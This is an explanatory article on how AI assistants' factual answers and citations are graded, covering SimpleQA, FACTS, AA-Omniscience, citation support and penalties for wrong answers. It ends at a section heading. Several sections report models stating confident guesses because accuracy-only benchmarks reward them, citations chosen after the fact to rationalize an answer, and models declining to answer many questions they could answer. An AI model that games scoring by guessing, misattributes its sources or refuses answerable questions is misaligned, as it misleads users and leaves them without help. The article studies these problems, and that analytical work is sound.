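# Evaluating the accuracy and source attribution of AI answers to factual questions

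## What there is to grade in a generated answer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI Mode answer factual questions in newly written sentences, sometimes with links to sources. A conventional search engine returns a ranked list of pages and leaves the reader to find the answer in them. Academics, journalists and the companies that build the assistants all grade the assistants' answers, but they do not all grade the same property, so two careful graders can give the same answer very different marks.

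### Two ways of producing an answer

An AI assistant is built on a language model, a program that produces text one short piece at a time. Training on a very large body of text sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine which piece is likely to come next. These parameters also store many facts, so a model can complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" without looking anything up. Researchers call this store parametric memory. It stops at the date of the training data and does not record where each fact came from. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on getting models to show their evidence. Only 25 dealt with parametric memory, and most of those just tested how well existing models attribute what they write.

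The other way is retrieval, commonly called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system fetches documents, usually by web search, and adds their text to the model's input before it answers. Google says that in AI Overviews and AI Mode, the two features that put generated answers into its search engine, the model also runs several related searches at once. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, these might cover the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and prevention. The system then writes a response from the retrieved pages and links to pages that support it. The model can still draw on its parametric memory when it has retrieved pages in its input.

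Many assistants can either search the web or answer directly, and the model usually chooses which to do. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web search tool*, Claude searches for recent events, current prices and details about people or organizations that might have changed, and answers directly on established facts, mathematics and basic science. OpenAI likewise tells developers that a model with its search tool can choose whether to search based on the prompt.

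A model may therefore answer without searching even when search is turned on. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 14,000 answers that search-enabled models gave to real users in March and April 2025. The logs showed no page visits for 24% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o models and 34% of those from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro. The exact percentages are only a rough guide, because the logs may have been incomplete and both companies have since moved to newer models.

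### Where the links come from

A citation is a link or reference attached to a claim or sentence in an answer. Systems produce citations in several ways. The crudest is to have the model write web addresses from memory, as *ExpertQA* (2023) did with GPT-4 in one of its test conditions. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) note in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that models without retrieval, especially early versions of ChatGPT, commonly produced broken links or made-up titles and authors. A system can also write the whole answer and then search for pages that match its claims, or retrieve pages first and have the model cite them as it writes. Schreieder and colleagues found that 58% of research systems that use outside documents retrieved them before writing, while 18% looked for evidence afterwards.

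How a system produces a citation limits what a reader can learn from it. If the system searched for a page after writing the sentence, the page may well confirm the sentence, but the citation doesn't show how the model arrived at it. A citation that the model writes along with the sentence might show this, but Wallat and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees it.

Commercial products can mix the routes. An earlier version of Google's guide for website owners, *AI features and your website*, described models that identify further supporting pages while they generate a response. That leaves it unclear which displayed links contributed to the text. In November 2026, Google added a document on how it chooses links and checks their accuracy, *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*. Schwartz (2026) reported the document as new in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected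 & Shown In AI Overviews & AI Mode*.

Links can also understate what the system read. OpenAI says in-line citations show only the most relevant references, and the full list of pages consulted is often longer. In the 2025 logs that Strauss and colleagues studied, the median answer from Perplexity's Sonar models drew on ten pages and cited five. The Gemini models gave no clickable citation in 92% of their answers, including many for which they had searched. Readers of these unlinked answers have no source to open, whether or not the system used any.

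Citations used to be even rarer. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) tested four AI search products in early 2023 but left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard because neither offered in-line citations at the time. ChatGPT may now cite sources whenever it searches, and OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* advises users to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer.

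### Correctness, support, faithfulness and source quality

The natural unit for grading an answer is the claim, a single checkable statement. Sentences are easier to separate, but one sentence can contain several claims. Liu and colleagues give the example "Cups can be made of glass or plastic", which contains two, but they still graded by the sentence to keep the work manageable. They also held that every statement about the outside world needs a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another.

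*Correctness* is whether what the answer says is true, whatever it cites.

*Support* is whether a cited source, read by itself, backs the claim attached to it. Liu and colleagues tested this by putting "According to the cited pages" in front of the statement and asking whether an ordinary listener would agree. A statement can pass this test even if the cited pages are wrong.

How much of the source the grader reads can affect the grade. In a sample response in Anthropic's documentation, Claude gives the date and town of the mathematician Claude Shannon's birth and cites Wikipedia, with a short excerpt from the article. The excerpt contains the date but not the town. A grader who read only the excerpt would find the town unsupported, while one who opened the article might find it there.

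*Faithfulness* is whether the cited source is one the model actually relied on in producing the claim. Wallat and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a model that has two documents in its input, one stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany and the other praising Berlin's night-life. Suppose the model answers "Berlin" and cites the document about the capital. It may have taken the answer from there. It may equally have produced the answer from parametric memory and then picked a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalization. The output is identical in both cases, so nobody can settle the matter by reading the answer and its source. (Their own definition is stricter: a faithful citation must have influenced the statement and must support it as well.)

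*Source quality* is whether the page was a good one to rely on. It is separate from whether the page supports the claim, since a gossip site can support a claim and still be a poor source. Eswaran, Golev and colleagues (2026), in *CryptoAnalystBench*, list something close to source quality as a separate requirement. Besides checking that claims have citations and that the citations support them, they ask whether the system picked the correct source among several that may contradict one another. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of Google's generated answers, also treats source quality and the fidelity of claims as two research questions.

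### Groundedness and faithfulness in the literature

Published work does not use these words consistently, so two "faithfulness" scores may measure unrelated things. The three definitions here are all versions of support. The *Faithfulness* page in the documentation for Ragas, a software tool for evaluating RAG systems, defines the score as the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports. Microsoft calls much the same property groundedness. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of summaries, calls a sentence faithful if the source document directly supports every factual claim in it.

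*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses "faithfulness" differently, to mean a match between the sources a model names as having influenced its answer and the sources that did. The meaning of "groundedness" also varies. In *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026), it is a score computed from attention, the internal weighting that a model gives to different parts of its input, while Google's guide uses "grounding" as another name for retrieval-augmented generation. Wallat and colleagues call support the "correctness" of a citation.

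Some of these differences are only in labeling, but some measures check different things. A score like Ragas's compares claims with everything the system retrieved, whereas a citation check compares each claim with the page the answer links to. If a system retrieves the right page but links to the wrong one, the claim passes the first check and fails the second. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) warn in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* that researchers in this area routinely conflate separate properties, such as whether a passage is relevant to a sentence and whether it supports that sentence. The large number of metrics adds to the confusion. Schreieder and colleagues counted 300 in the 134 papers they reviewed, but found only two evaluation frameworks that more than one study had used.

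### One invented answer, several grades

In an invented example, someone asks an assistant when the lighthouse in the fictional town of Port Ellery began operating. The assistant replies in four sentences, which each make one claim and together contain five links.

| Sentence in the invented answer | True? | Links | What the linked pages contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse first shone in 1874. | Yes | 3 | A county history gives 1874; a hotel page and a harbour guide give no date |
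| It stands 41 metres tall. | No, 31 metres | 1 | A tourist brochure misprints the height as 41 metres |
| Engineers electrified the lamp in 1931. | Yes | 1 | A history of the fishing fleet never mentions the lamp |
| It closes to visitors in winter. | Yes | 0 | |

Graders can correctly give this answer different scores, depending on what they count. A grader who marks only the main answer gives full marks, because the user asked for a date and got the right one. A grader who checks every claim against the facts finds three of four true, or 75%. A grader who opens the links finds support for two of the four sentences, those giving the opening date and the height. This share, 50%, is citation recall. A grader who counts links instead finds that only two of the five, the county history and the brochure, support the sentences they accompany. This share, 40%, is citation precision.

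The measures can also conflict. If the developers correct the height to 31 metres but leave the link to the brochure in place, every claim is now true. Yet citation recall falls from 50% to 25% and citation precision from 40% to 20%, because the brochure no longer supports the sentence. If they instead leave the text alone and delete the links to the hotel and the harbour guide, citation precision rises to 67%, though the reader learns nothing new.

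The table omits faithfulness because the text alone cannot establish it. Still, the link on the one false sentence is probably the most faithful of the five, since a model is unlikely to arrive at 41 metres independently when the brochure has the same misprint. The problem with that link was source quality. The model may have taken the date from the county history, or it may already have had 1874 in its parameters.

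### Who grades, and what for

Most published grades come from benchmarks, audits or user studies. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring rule, which lets researchers test different models on the same material. Eswaran and colleagues, for instance, built theirs from 198 questions that real users had asked about cryptocurrency. An audit is an outside test of a product as users encounter it. Liu and colleagues, for example, put 1,450 queries to each of four search products and had people judge the responses. In a user study, researchers show people answers and measure what they believe, check or do afterwards.

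The choice of test depends on what researchers think a grade should measure. Five views are common, and many researchers hold more than one. The simplest is that a grade should measure whether the answer is true, which also requires deciding how to score refusals, where an assistant declines to answer or admits that it doesn't know. A second view is that an answer should earn credit for the claims its cited sources support, because readers can check those. A third is that citations should be honest, meaning that the links should be the sources the model used. A fourth view comes from journalists and fact-checkers, who apply editorial standards under which an answer with no false sentences can still mislead by leaving out context or presenting opinion as fact. The fifth is that a grade should measure whether readers come away with accurate beliefs and a sensible degree of trust.

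Whichever view a grader takes, the results depend on four more questions. Do true answers tend to come with sources that support them, so that one grade can stand in for the other? How much does the error rate change with the choice of test questions? Can a language model that grades answers, called a model judge, replace human graders? What can a grader still measure when an answer has no links and there are no ranked results to compare it with?

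## Grading answers against the truth

Someone who asks an assistant when a lighthouse opened wants the right year. If the assistant gives the wrong one, a link to a page with the same mistake doesn't help, and may do harm by making the mistake look checked. Most graders accept this argument for grading answers by correctness, at least in part. Correctness also applies to answers with and without links, so a grader can use it to compare a model that searches the web with one that answers from its parameters.

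Grading an answer against the truth requires someone to establish the truth first. Researchers can settle the right answer to a short question in advance. They usually can't do this for long answers, so they break the text into claims and check each one. With both kinds, they must also decide how to score a refusal, and that decision can reverse how models rank.

### SimpleQA

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, quickly became a standard test of short factual answers. It has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain how they built it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. An annotator wrote each question to have one indisputable answer, which often meant asking "which city" rather than "where". The answer also had to stay the same over time and be something a person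 could have found by the end of 2023. The annotator then read answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and dropped the question if none of them was wrong. A second annotator answered the question without seeing the first annotator's answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites.

As a last check, a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions, and an automatic grader marked 5.6% of those answers wrong. When Wei and colleagues read the mismatches, they found that about half were mistakes by the annotator or the grader. The rest were faults in the test, so they estimated its error rate at about 3%. Some questions were ambiguous, and reputable sources disagreed on others. For example, Wikipedia and history.com give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve.

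A language model grades each response by comparing it with the reference answer. One of the questions is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. The three possible grades are:

- *Correct*: the response contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it.
- *Incorrect*: the response contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect.
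- *Not attempted*: the response doesn't fully give the reference answer and doesn't contradict it either. "I don't know" falls here, and so does advice to look the answer up.

OpenAI combines the grades into an F-score. Let *c*, *i* and *n* be the numbers of correct, incorrect and not-attempted responses. The score is the harmonic mean (an average that stays close to the lower of two numbers) of the share correct among all questions, *c*/(*c*+*i*+*n*), and the share correct among attempted questions, *c*/(*c*+*i*). This simplifies to:

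F = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*)

In 2024, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and declined 1.0%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and declined 35.0%. The F-score gives some credit for declining, which narrowed the gap, but GPT-4o still scored higher, with 38.4 to Claude's 35.0.

The F-score still rewards some guessing. One extra attempt with a chance *p* of being right adds 2*p* to the numerator on average, and adds 1 to the denominator whether the guess is right or wrong, so guessing raises the score on average whenever *p* is more than half the current score. For GPT-4o, that meant any guess with a better than 19% chance of being right. This threshold is usually lower than the one Wei and colleagues give, which is that a model gains by guessing whenever it is more than 50% sure.

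### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

A year later, a team at Google went through the questions again. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found wrong reference answers and a good deal of repetition. The original has 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, for example. They cut the set in stages:

| What Haas and colleagues did | Questions left |
|---|---|
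| Started from the original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Kept one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Removed near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Removed questions whose source sites use AI companies' opt-out controls | 1,855 |
| Balanced topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
| Removed questions with conflicting sources, and fixed some answers | 1,073 |
| Dropped easy questions | 1,000 |

They also changed the grading. The original grader had marked 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 as incorrect because the reference answer was 2,111,578. The new reference answers give an acceptable range for such numbers. On the same 1,073 questions, this change raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4. Responses that list several candidates without choosing one now count as not attempted, so a model can't gain by listing guesses.

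Average scores hardly changed, because cleaning the test made it easier and selecting hard questions made it harder. But scores fell by 3.5 points for GPT-4o, 4.0 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. Haas and colleagues selected the hard questions by testing GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of those drops may come from the selection rather than the corrections.

The ranking also depends on whether declined questions are counted. GPT-5 answered 50.9% of all questions correctly and Claude Opus 4 only 19.2%, mainly because Claude Opus 4 declined nearly two-thirds of them. On the questions each model attempted, their accuracy was about the same, at 53.8% for GPT-5 and 54.1% for Claude Opus 4.

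### Scores with and without search

SimpleQA scores still differed widely between models in early 2026. In February, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with default settings on all 4,326 questions. Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% correctly, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each 49%, and Claude Opus 4.5 37%.

With search it is a different test. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect results on SimpleQA Verified once models can use tools, and they advise against using it for anything except parametric memory. The result isn't surprising, since the annotators needed a web page for every answer. (Auditors have nevertheless put SimpleQA questions to Google's AI Overviews, mainly to see how often true answers come with good sources.)

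Testing search takes questions that a single lookup won't settle. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe a suite of four tests that Google published in December 2025. FACTS Parametric has 2,104 short questions for models to answer from memory. FACTS Search has 1,884 that mostly need several steps, such as finding the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* (*Grave of the Vampire*). Every model uses the same search engine, so the results don't depend on whose search is better. These were the accuracies of six of the 15 models that Google tested:

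| Model | FACTS Parametric (memory) | FACTS Search (with search) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Grok 4 | 58.6% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8% | 67.3% |

The two columns come from different questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure the gain from search. The best of the 15 models scored about 60 points more than the worst when answering from memory, but only 24 points more with search. That fits the idea that search makes up for much of what a model doesn't know. Neither column shows an everyday error rate, because Google kept a Parametric question only if five openly available models had all failed it, and dropped Search questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching.

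Later models do much better from memory. AA-Omniscience is a test of 6,000 expert-level questions, answered without search and run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. In November 2025, Jackson, Keating and colleagues found in *AA-Omniscience* that no model got more than 39% right. In later rounds from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3 Pro Preview raised the record to 56% and Claude Fable 5.1 then raised it to 67%. By then, the leading models of two companies were almost level on the test's main score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. GPT-6 Astra had 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 43.

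In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell. Even so, Claude Fable 5.2 leads the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 79% correct and a main score of 67. Short-answer tests can still distinguish between models, but only if somebody keeps replacing the questions. A SimpleQA score from 2024 or 2025 is of little use for judging an assistant today.

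### Long answers, claim by claim

Most answers are longer than a name or a date, but Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that answers short questions correctly also gets its facts right in a long reply. A model might give a birth date correctly when asked for it but get it wrong in a biography. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) tests this directly by having a model answer five short questions one at a time, then a single long question that combines all five. A model judge compares both sets of answers with the same reference answers.

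That test works because the researchers chose the facts beforehand. For a free-form reply, there is no list of right answers to compare with. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) established the usual way around this in *FActScore*. Jerry Wei, Chengrun Yang and colleagues (2024) developed it further in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, with a grading procedure named SAFE. Suppose an assistant writes about the invented Port Ellery lighthouse: "It first shone in 1874 and stands 41 metres tall. It closes to visitors in winter." Grading goes like this:

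1. *Split the answer.* A language model divides the two sentences into three claims, about the date, the height and the winter closure.
2. *Make each claim stand alone.* "It closes to visitors in winter" becomes "The Port Ellery lighthouse closes to visitors in winter". Otherwise there would be nothing to search for.
3. *Search for evidence.* FActScore looks for matching passages in Wikipedia. In SAFE, a language model writes Google queries, reads the results and can write more queries. SAFE also sets aside claims that have no bearing on the question.
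4. *Label the claim.* A model decides whether the evidence supports it.

The FActScore of an answer is the share of its claims labeled "supported". When Min and colleagues had people label biographies written by ChatGPT in 2023, the score was 58%.

"Supported" here means that the grader found evidence for the claim, whether or not the answer cited any. Support is only an estimate of truth, because both methods check claims against sources that can be incomplete or wrong. FActScore counts a true claim against the model if Wikipedia omits it, and SAFE can pass a false claim if its search turns up a page with the same error, such as the Port Ellery brochure with its misprinted height.

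A plain share of supported claims also favors saying very little, because one safe sentence scores 100%. SAFE's authors therefore proposed F1@K, where K is the number of supported claims that a reader would want. If an answer has *S* supported and *N* unsupported claims, then:

- precision is P = *S*/(*S*+*N*)
- recall is R = *S*/K, with a maximum of 1
- F1@K = 2PR/(P+R), or 0 if *S* is 0

An answer with three supported claims and one unsupported claim has a precision of 3/4. If K is 6, its recall is 3/6, so F1@6 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.60. A reply that gives only the opening date has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/6, so its F1@6 is 0.29. The longer answer scores higher despite its mistake. If K is 1, which suits a reader who wants only the date, the longer answer scores 0.86 and the short one scores 1. The SAFE paper used K values of 64 and 178, the median and maximum number of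 claims in the responses it studied, which suit readers who want essay-length answers.

### How splitting changes the score

How a grader divides text into claims affects the score. Suppose the sentence about the lighthouse's height had been "The white granite tower stands 41 metres tall", and only the height was wrong. The answer's other three sentences are all true. A grader who treats each sentence as one claim finds three of four true, or 75%. A grader who separates color, material and height finds five of six true, or 83%.

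In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024), Wanner and colleagues split the same texts into claims in different ways and found that FActScore is sensitive to the choice of method. Jiang and colleagues showed in *Core* (2024) that models can also inflate this kind of score by making obvious or repeated claims, and proposed counting only claims that are distinct and informative. Advice, opinions and hypotheticals have no truth value, so *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only claims that can be verified.

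These are improvements, but none of them establishes a single correct way to split an answer into claims. A factuality percentage for long answers therefore means little without the name of the method that produced it. Comparisons between models are more reliable if the same splitter processed all the answers, though a model that fills its sentences with small, safe details may still score higher than one that writes plainly.

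A related problem is that one mistake can count many times. If an assistant describes the wrong lighthouse, every claim about the right one may fail. *KGHaluBench* (2026) deals with this by checking in two stages. The grader first compares the response with a description of the person or thing in question. Only responses that pass go on to a check of individual facts, and the benchmark reports the two error rates separately. The first rate leaves refusals out:

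entity-level rate = responses about the wrong thing / (all responses − refusals)

FACTS Multimodal, a test in Google's FACTS suite with about 1,500 questions about images, grades each answer as a whole instead of splitting it. People write a list of facts for each question in advance and mark the essential ones. A model then checks whether the response covers the essential facts and whether it contradicts the list, the image or common knowledge. A response counts as accurate only if it passes both checks. One model's description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it gave the wrong color and location for the artist's signature.

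Models with similar overall accuracy can differ on the two checks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had overall accuracies of 46.9% and 44.1%. Gemini covered the essential facts more often, in 67.7% of its responses compared with 59.9% for GPT-5, but GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often, in 64.7% compared with 58.8%. This method requires people to write a list for every question, so it can't grade answers to whatever users ask.

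The remaining part of the suite is FACTS Grounding. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a document and asked for a long response based on it. Graders check the response against the document, so the test measures something closer to support than to correctness. Models can be good at one and poor at the other. OpenAI's o3 was among the better models on FACTS Parametric, with 57.1%, but scored only 36.2% on Grounding. Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 13 points on Parametric and lost to it by 5 on Grounding. Google's headline "FACTS Score" averages all four tests, so the separate scores are more useful to anyone who cares about one property.

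### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Many tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a large part of why models still state falsehoods with confidence. They compare models to students in an exam where a wrong answer scores zero, the same as a blank. A student who wants the best mark never leaves a blank, because even an unlikely guess might earn a point. A model that can search has the same incentive to guess when the search doesn't settle the question.

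Two OpenAI models show the effect. In the 2026 version of the work, Kalai and colleagues report these SimpleQA results:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, but most people would rather use GPT-5-mini, which gives barely a quarter as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues also looked at ten influential benchmarks in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and other areas, and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by such scores, and Kalai and colleagues argue that a few specialized hallucination tests can't outweigh all the other benchmarks.

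Grading on accuracy rewards guessing as a matter of simple arithmetic, but the claim that this causes hallucinations is weaker. In *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, OpenAI grants that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations but says they set the wrong incentives. Kalai and colleagues themselves trace many errors to an earlier stage, when a model first learns from text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model at that stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The incentives also don't affect every developer equally. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 declined to answer 64.5% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, although Anthropic faced the same leaderboards as other developers.

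### Deriving a penalty for wrong answers

The obvious remedy is to take points away for mistakes. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model that has a probability *p* of being right can expect this from answering:

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × L

Answering beats refusing when this is above zero, which means when *p* is greater than L/(1+L). If the grader wants models to answer only when they are more than *t* confident, L/(1+L) has to equal *t*. Solving for L gives the penalty:

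L = *t*/(1 − *t*)

With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is exactly 75% sure can expect 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as from refusing. At 80% it can expect 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, so it should answer. At 60% it can expect 0.60 − 1.20 = −0.60, so it should refuse. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9. With no penalty, the threshold is 0 and the test is an ordinary right-or-wrong exam. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty for 75% as 2, which is a slip. The 2026 version has 3.)

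Penalties of this kind are old, but Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric, and doing this in mainstream benchmarks rather than in another special test. A model could then guess freely when mistakes carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is large. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini and o4-mini to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions and answered 21.8% correctly, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. Its earlier low accuracy had come from caution, since it knew at least as much as o4-mini.

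They also tested whether open rubrics would encourage a simple remedy for hallucination, in which the model answers each question twice and declines if its answers conflict. Under ordinary scoring, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who wants a high leaderboard rank would drop it. With a stated penalty of 1, the remedy raised the model's average score from 0.46 to 0.55. With no penalty, the instruction was never to decline, so the model compared its two answers to pick the better one, and accuracy rose slightly to 73%. The other three models showed the same pattern.

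Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that stating the penalty has a drawback. Users almost never say how bad a mistake would be for them, so a model may do well with a stated threshold and still misjudge an ordinary question.

### The Omniscience index

AA-Omniscience uses the penalty of 1. The grader sorts responses into correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and not attempted (*a*), and the index is:

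index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

It runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores above zero only if it gives more right answers than wrong ones. Artificial Analysis has called it the net score since the October 2026 revision. The instructions tell the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that declining is better than being wrong, which makes the rubric about half open in Kalai and colleagues' terms.

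When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above zero. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, which puts its index at about −10. Claude Opus 4.1 had a lower accuracy, 36%, but the highest index, 4.8.

Jackson and colleagues call that second percentage the hallucination rate, *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*). The name is easy to misread, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, not among all questions. In one round before the revision, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%. This only means that the model almost never gave a wrong answer when it didn't give the right one. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero.

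Claude Fable 5.2 is the opposite case. It answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, so it must be wrong on about 12%. It declines or gets partly right the remaining 9%, which means it still gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly. It leads because it answers more questions correctly, as Artificial Analysis (2026) also said of its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, in June. Two versions of Gemini 4 have much lower hallucination rates, at 4%, but also lower net scores.

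According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience is now one of nine tests in the company's general ranking of models. This partly addresses Kalai and colleagues' complaint that tests which penalize errors never count toward the rankings that matter.

### The case against heavy penalties

Penalties for wrong answers can also reward a model for refusing too often. A model that refused every question would score 0 on the Omniscience index, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models in 2025. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that no real model behaves that way. The most cautious model they tested attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%. Heavier penalties make the problem worse. When Kalai and colleagues set penalties of 3 and 9 and stated them in the question, all four of their models scored below zero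 without the double-answer remedy, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

Kalai and colleagues interpret that result as evidence that the models are overconfident. It is also a reason for caution about the score, because people consult assistants to find things out, and a refusal leaves them without an answer even when the model would have been right.

To show how much this matters, the table applies different penalties to the same December 2025 FACTS Search results for three models. The models weren't told about any penalty, so the table shows how the grader's choice of penalty affects the ranking, not how the models would respond to a stated rule.

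| | Correct | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 11.8% | 83.8 | 72.0 | 48.4 | −22.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.2% | 9.9% | 73.2 | 63.3 | 43.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 65.0% | 8.1% | 65.0 | 56.9 | 40.7 | −7.9 |
| A model that always refuses | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 or less, Gemini 3 Pro ranks first and the model that always refuses ranks last. At a penalty of 9, the order is exactly reversed. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 swap places at a penalty of about 5.6, which suits a reader who wants an answer only if it is at least 85% likely to be right.

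Some researchers have looked for a score that penalizes both frequent wrong answers and declining to answer too often. *KARL* (2026), which describes a way of training models to recognize the limits of what they know, uses a reliability score of this kind. But any such score has to weigh errors against refusals, and the right weighting depends on the question. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator, which could do a great deal.

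## Grading answers against the sources they cite

A grader can judge whether an answer is true only if they can find out the truth. Reference works disagree even on when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, and disputes over medicine or recent politics are harder to settle. Checking whether a source supports an answer is easier, because anyone who can open the cited page can compare it with the sentence that cites it, without deciding whether the page is right.

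Support also matters to readers. People usually ask an assistant because they don't know the answer, so they need the source to judge what it tells them. If a sentence is true but no cited page supports it, they can confirm it only by searching for evidence themselves. Liu and colleagues use the term "verifiability", taken from Wikipedia's content policy, for whether the cited sources support a statement, and they distinguish it from factuality. In their view, the grader doesn't have to judge whether a statement is true, because the aim is to let readers examine the evidence and decide for themselves.

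### From TREC to the "according to" test

In 1999, a question-answering track was added to TREC, a series of evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs for search systems. Systems in this track had to return a document along with each answer. NIST's *TREC-9 Track Evaluation* lists the three grades that assessors used in the following round: correct, incorrect and "not supported", which meant that the answer was right but the document didn't support it. According to NIST's *QA Judgments*, strict scoring counted unsupported answers as wrong and lenient scoring counted them as right. For example, a system that correctly answered "Berlin" but returned an article about the city's restaurants would pass only under lenient scoring.

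Assessors accepted an answer that its document supported, even if the document was wrong. *Overview of the TREC 2006 Question Answering Track* (Dang, Lin and Kelly, 2006) explains that "Ronald Reagan" had counted as a correct answer to who is president of the United States if it came with an article from 1987, even when newer articles in the collection supported George Bush. In 2006 the assessors therefore split the top grade. An answer that its document supported was "locally correct" if a later document contradicted it and "globally correct" if none did. Only globally correct answers counted toward accuracy.

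The modern version of the test comes from a 2021 Google paper, *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, by Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues. The paper defines a property called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which a sentence *s* has with respect to a source *P* if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to *P*, *s*".

Most sentences need some interpretation before anyone can apply the test. Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "He was 25 years old". The grader has to test the full meaning, which is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. Rashkin and colleagues therefore had annotators work in two steps:

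1. *Can you understand the answer?* Annotators see the answer and any earlier conversation, but not the source. An answer fails if, for example, nobody can tell whom "he" refers to.
2. *Does the source support all of it?* Annotators then see the source. One unsupported detail is enough to fail the answer, and so is wording that misleads or leaves out important context.

Hiding the source in the first step stops annotators from using it to fill gaps in the answer. The reported percentage of supported answers covers only those that passed this step. In one test on 200 conversational questions, a small version of Google's T5 model gave understandable answers to 43.0%, and the sources supported 82.6% of those, so about 36% of all the answers passed both steps.

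The work also shows that not everyone can check every answer against its source. If a page gives the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, it supports a total of 558 minutes for the trilogy only if the reader adds them up and knows that these three films make up the trilogy. Annotators could also flag a source as too hard to understand without expert knowledge. Rashkin and colleagues left flagged items out of the scores, although these may be the most important items in medicine or law.

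### Citation recall and citation precision

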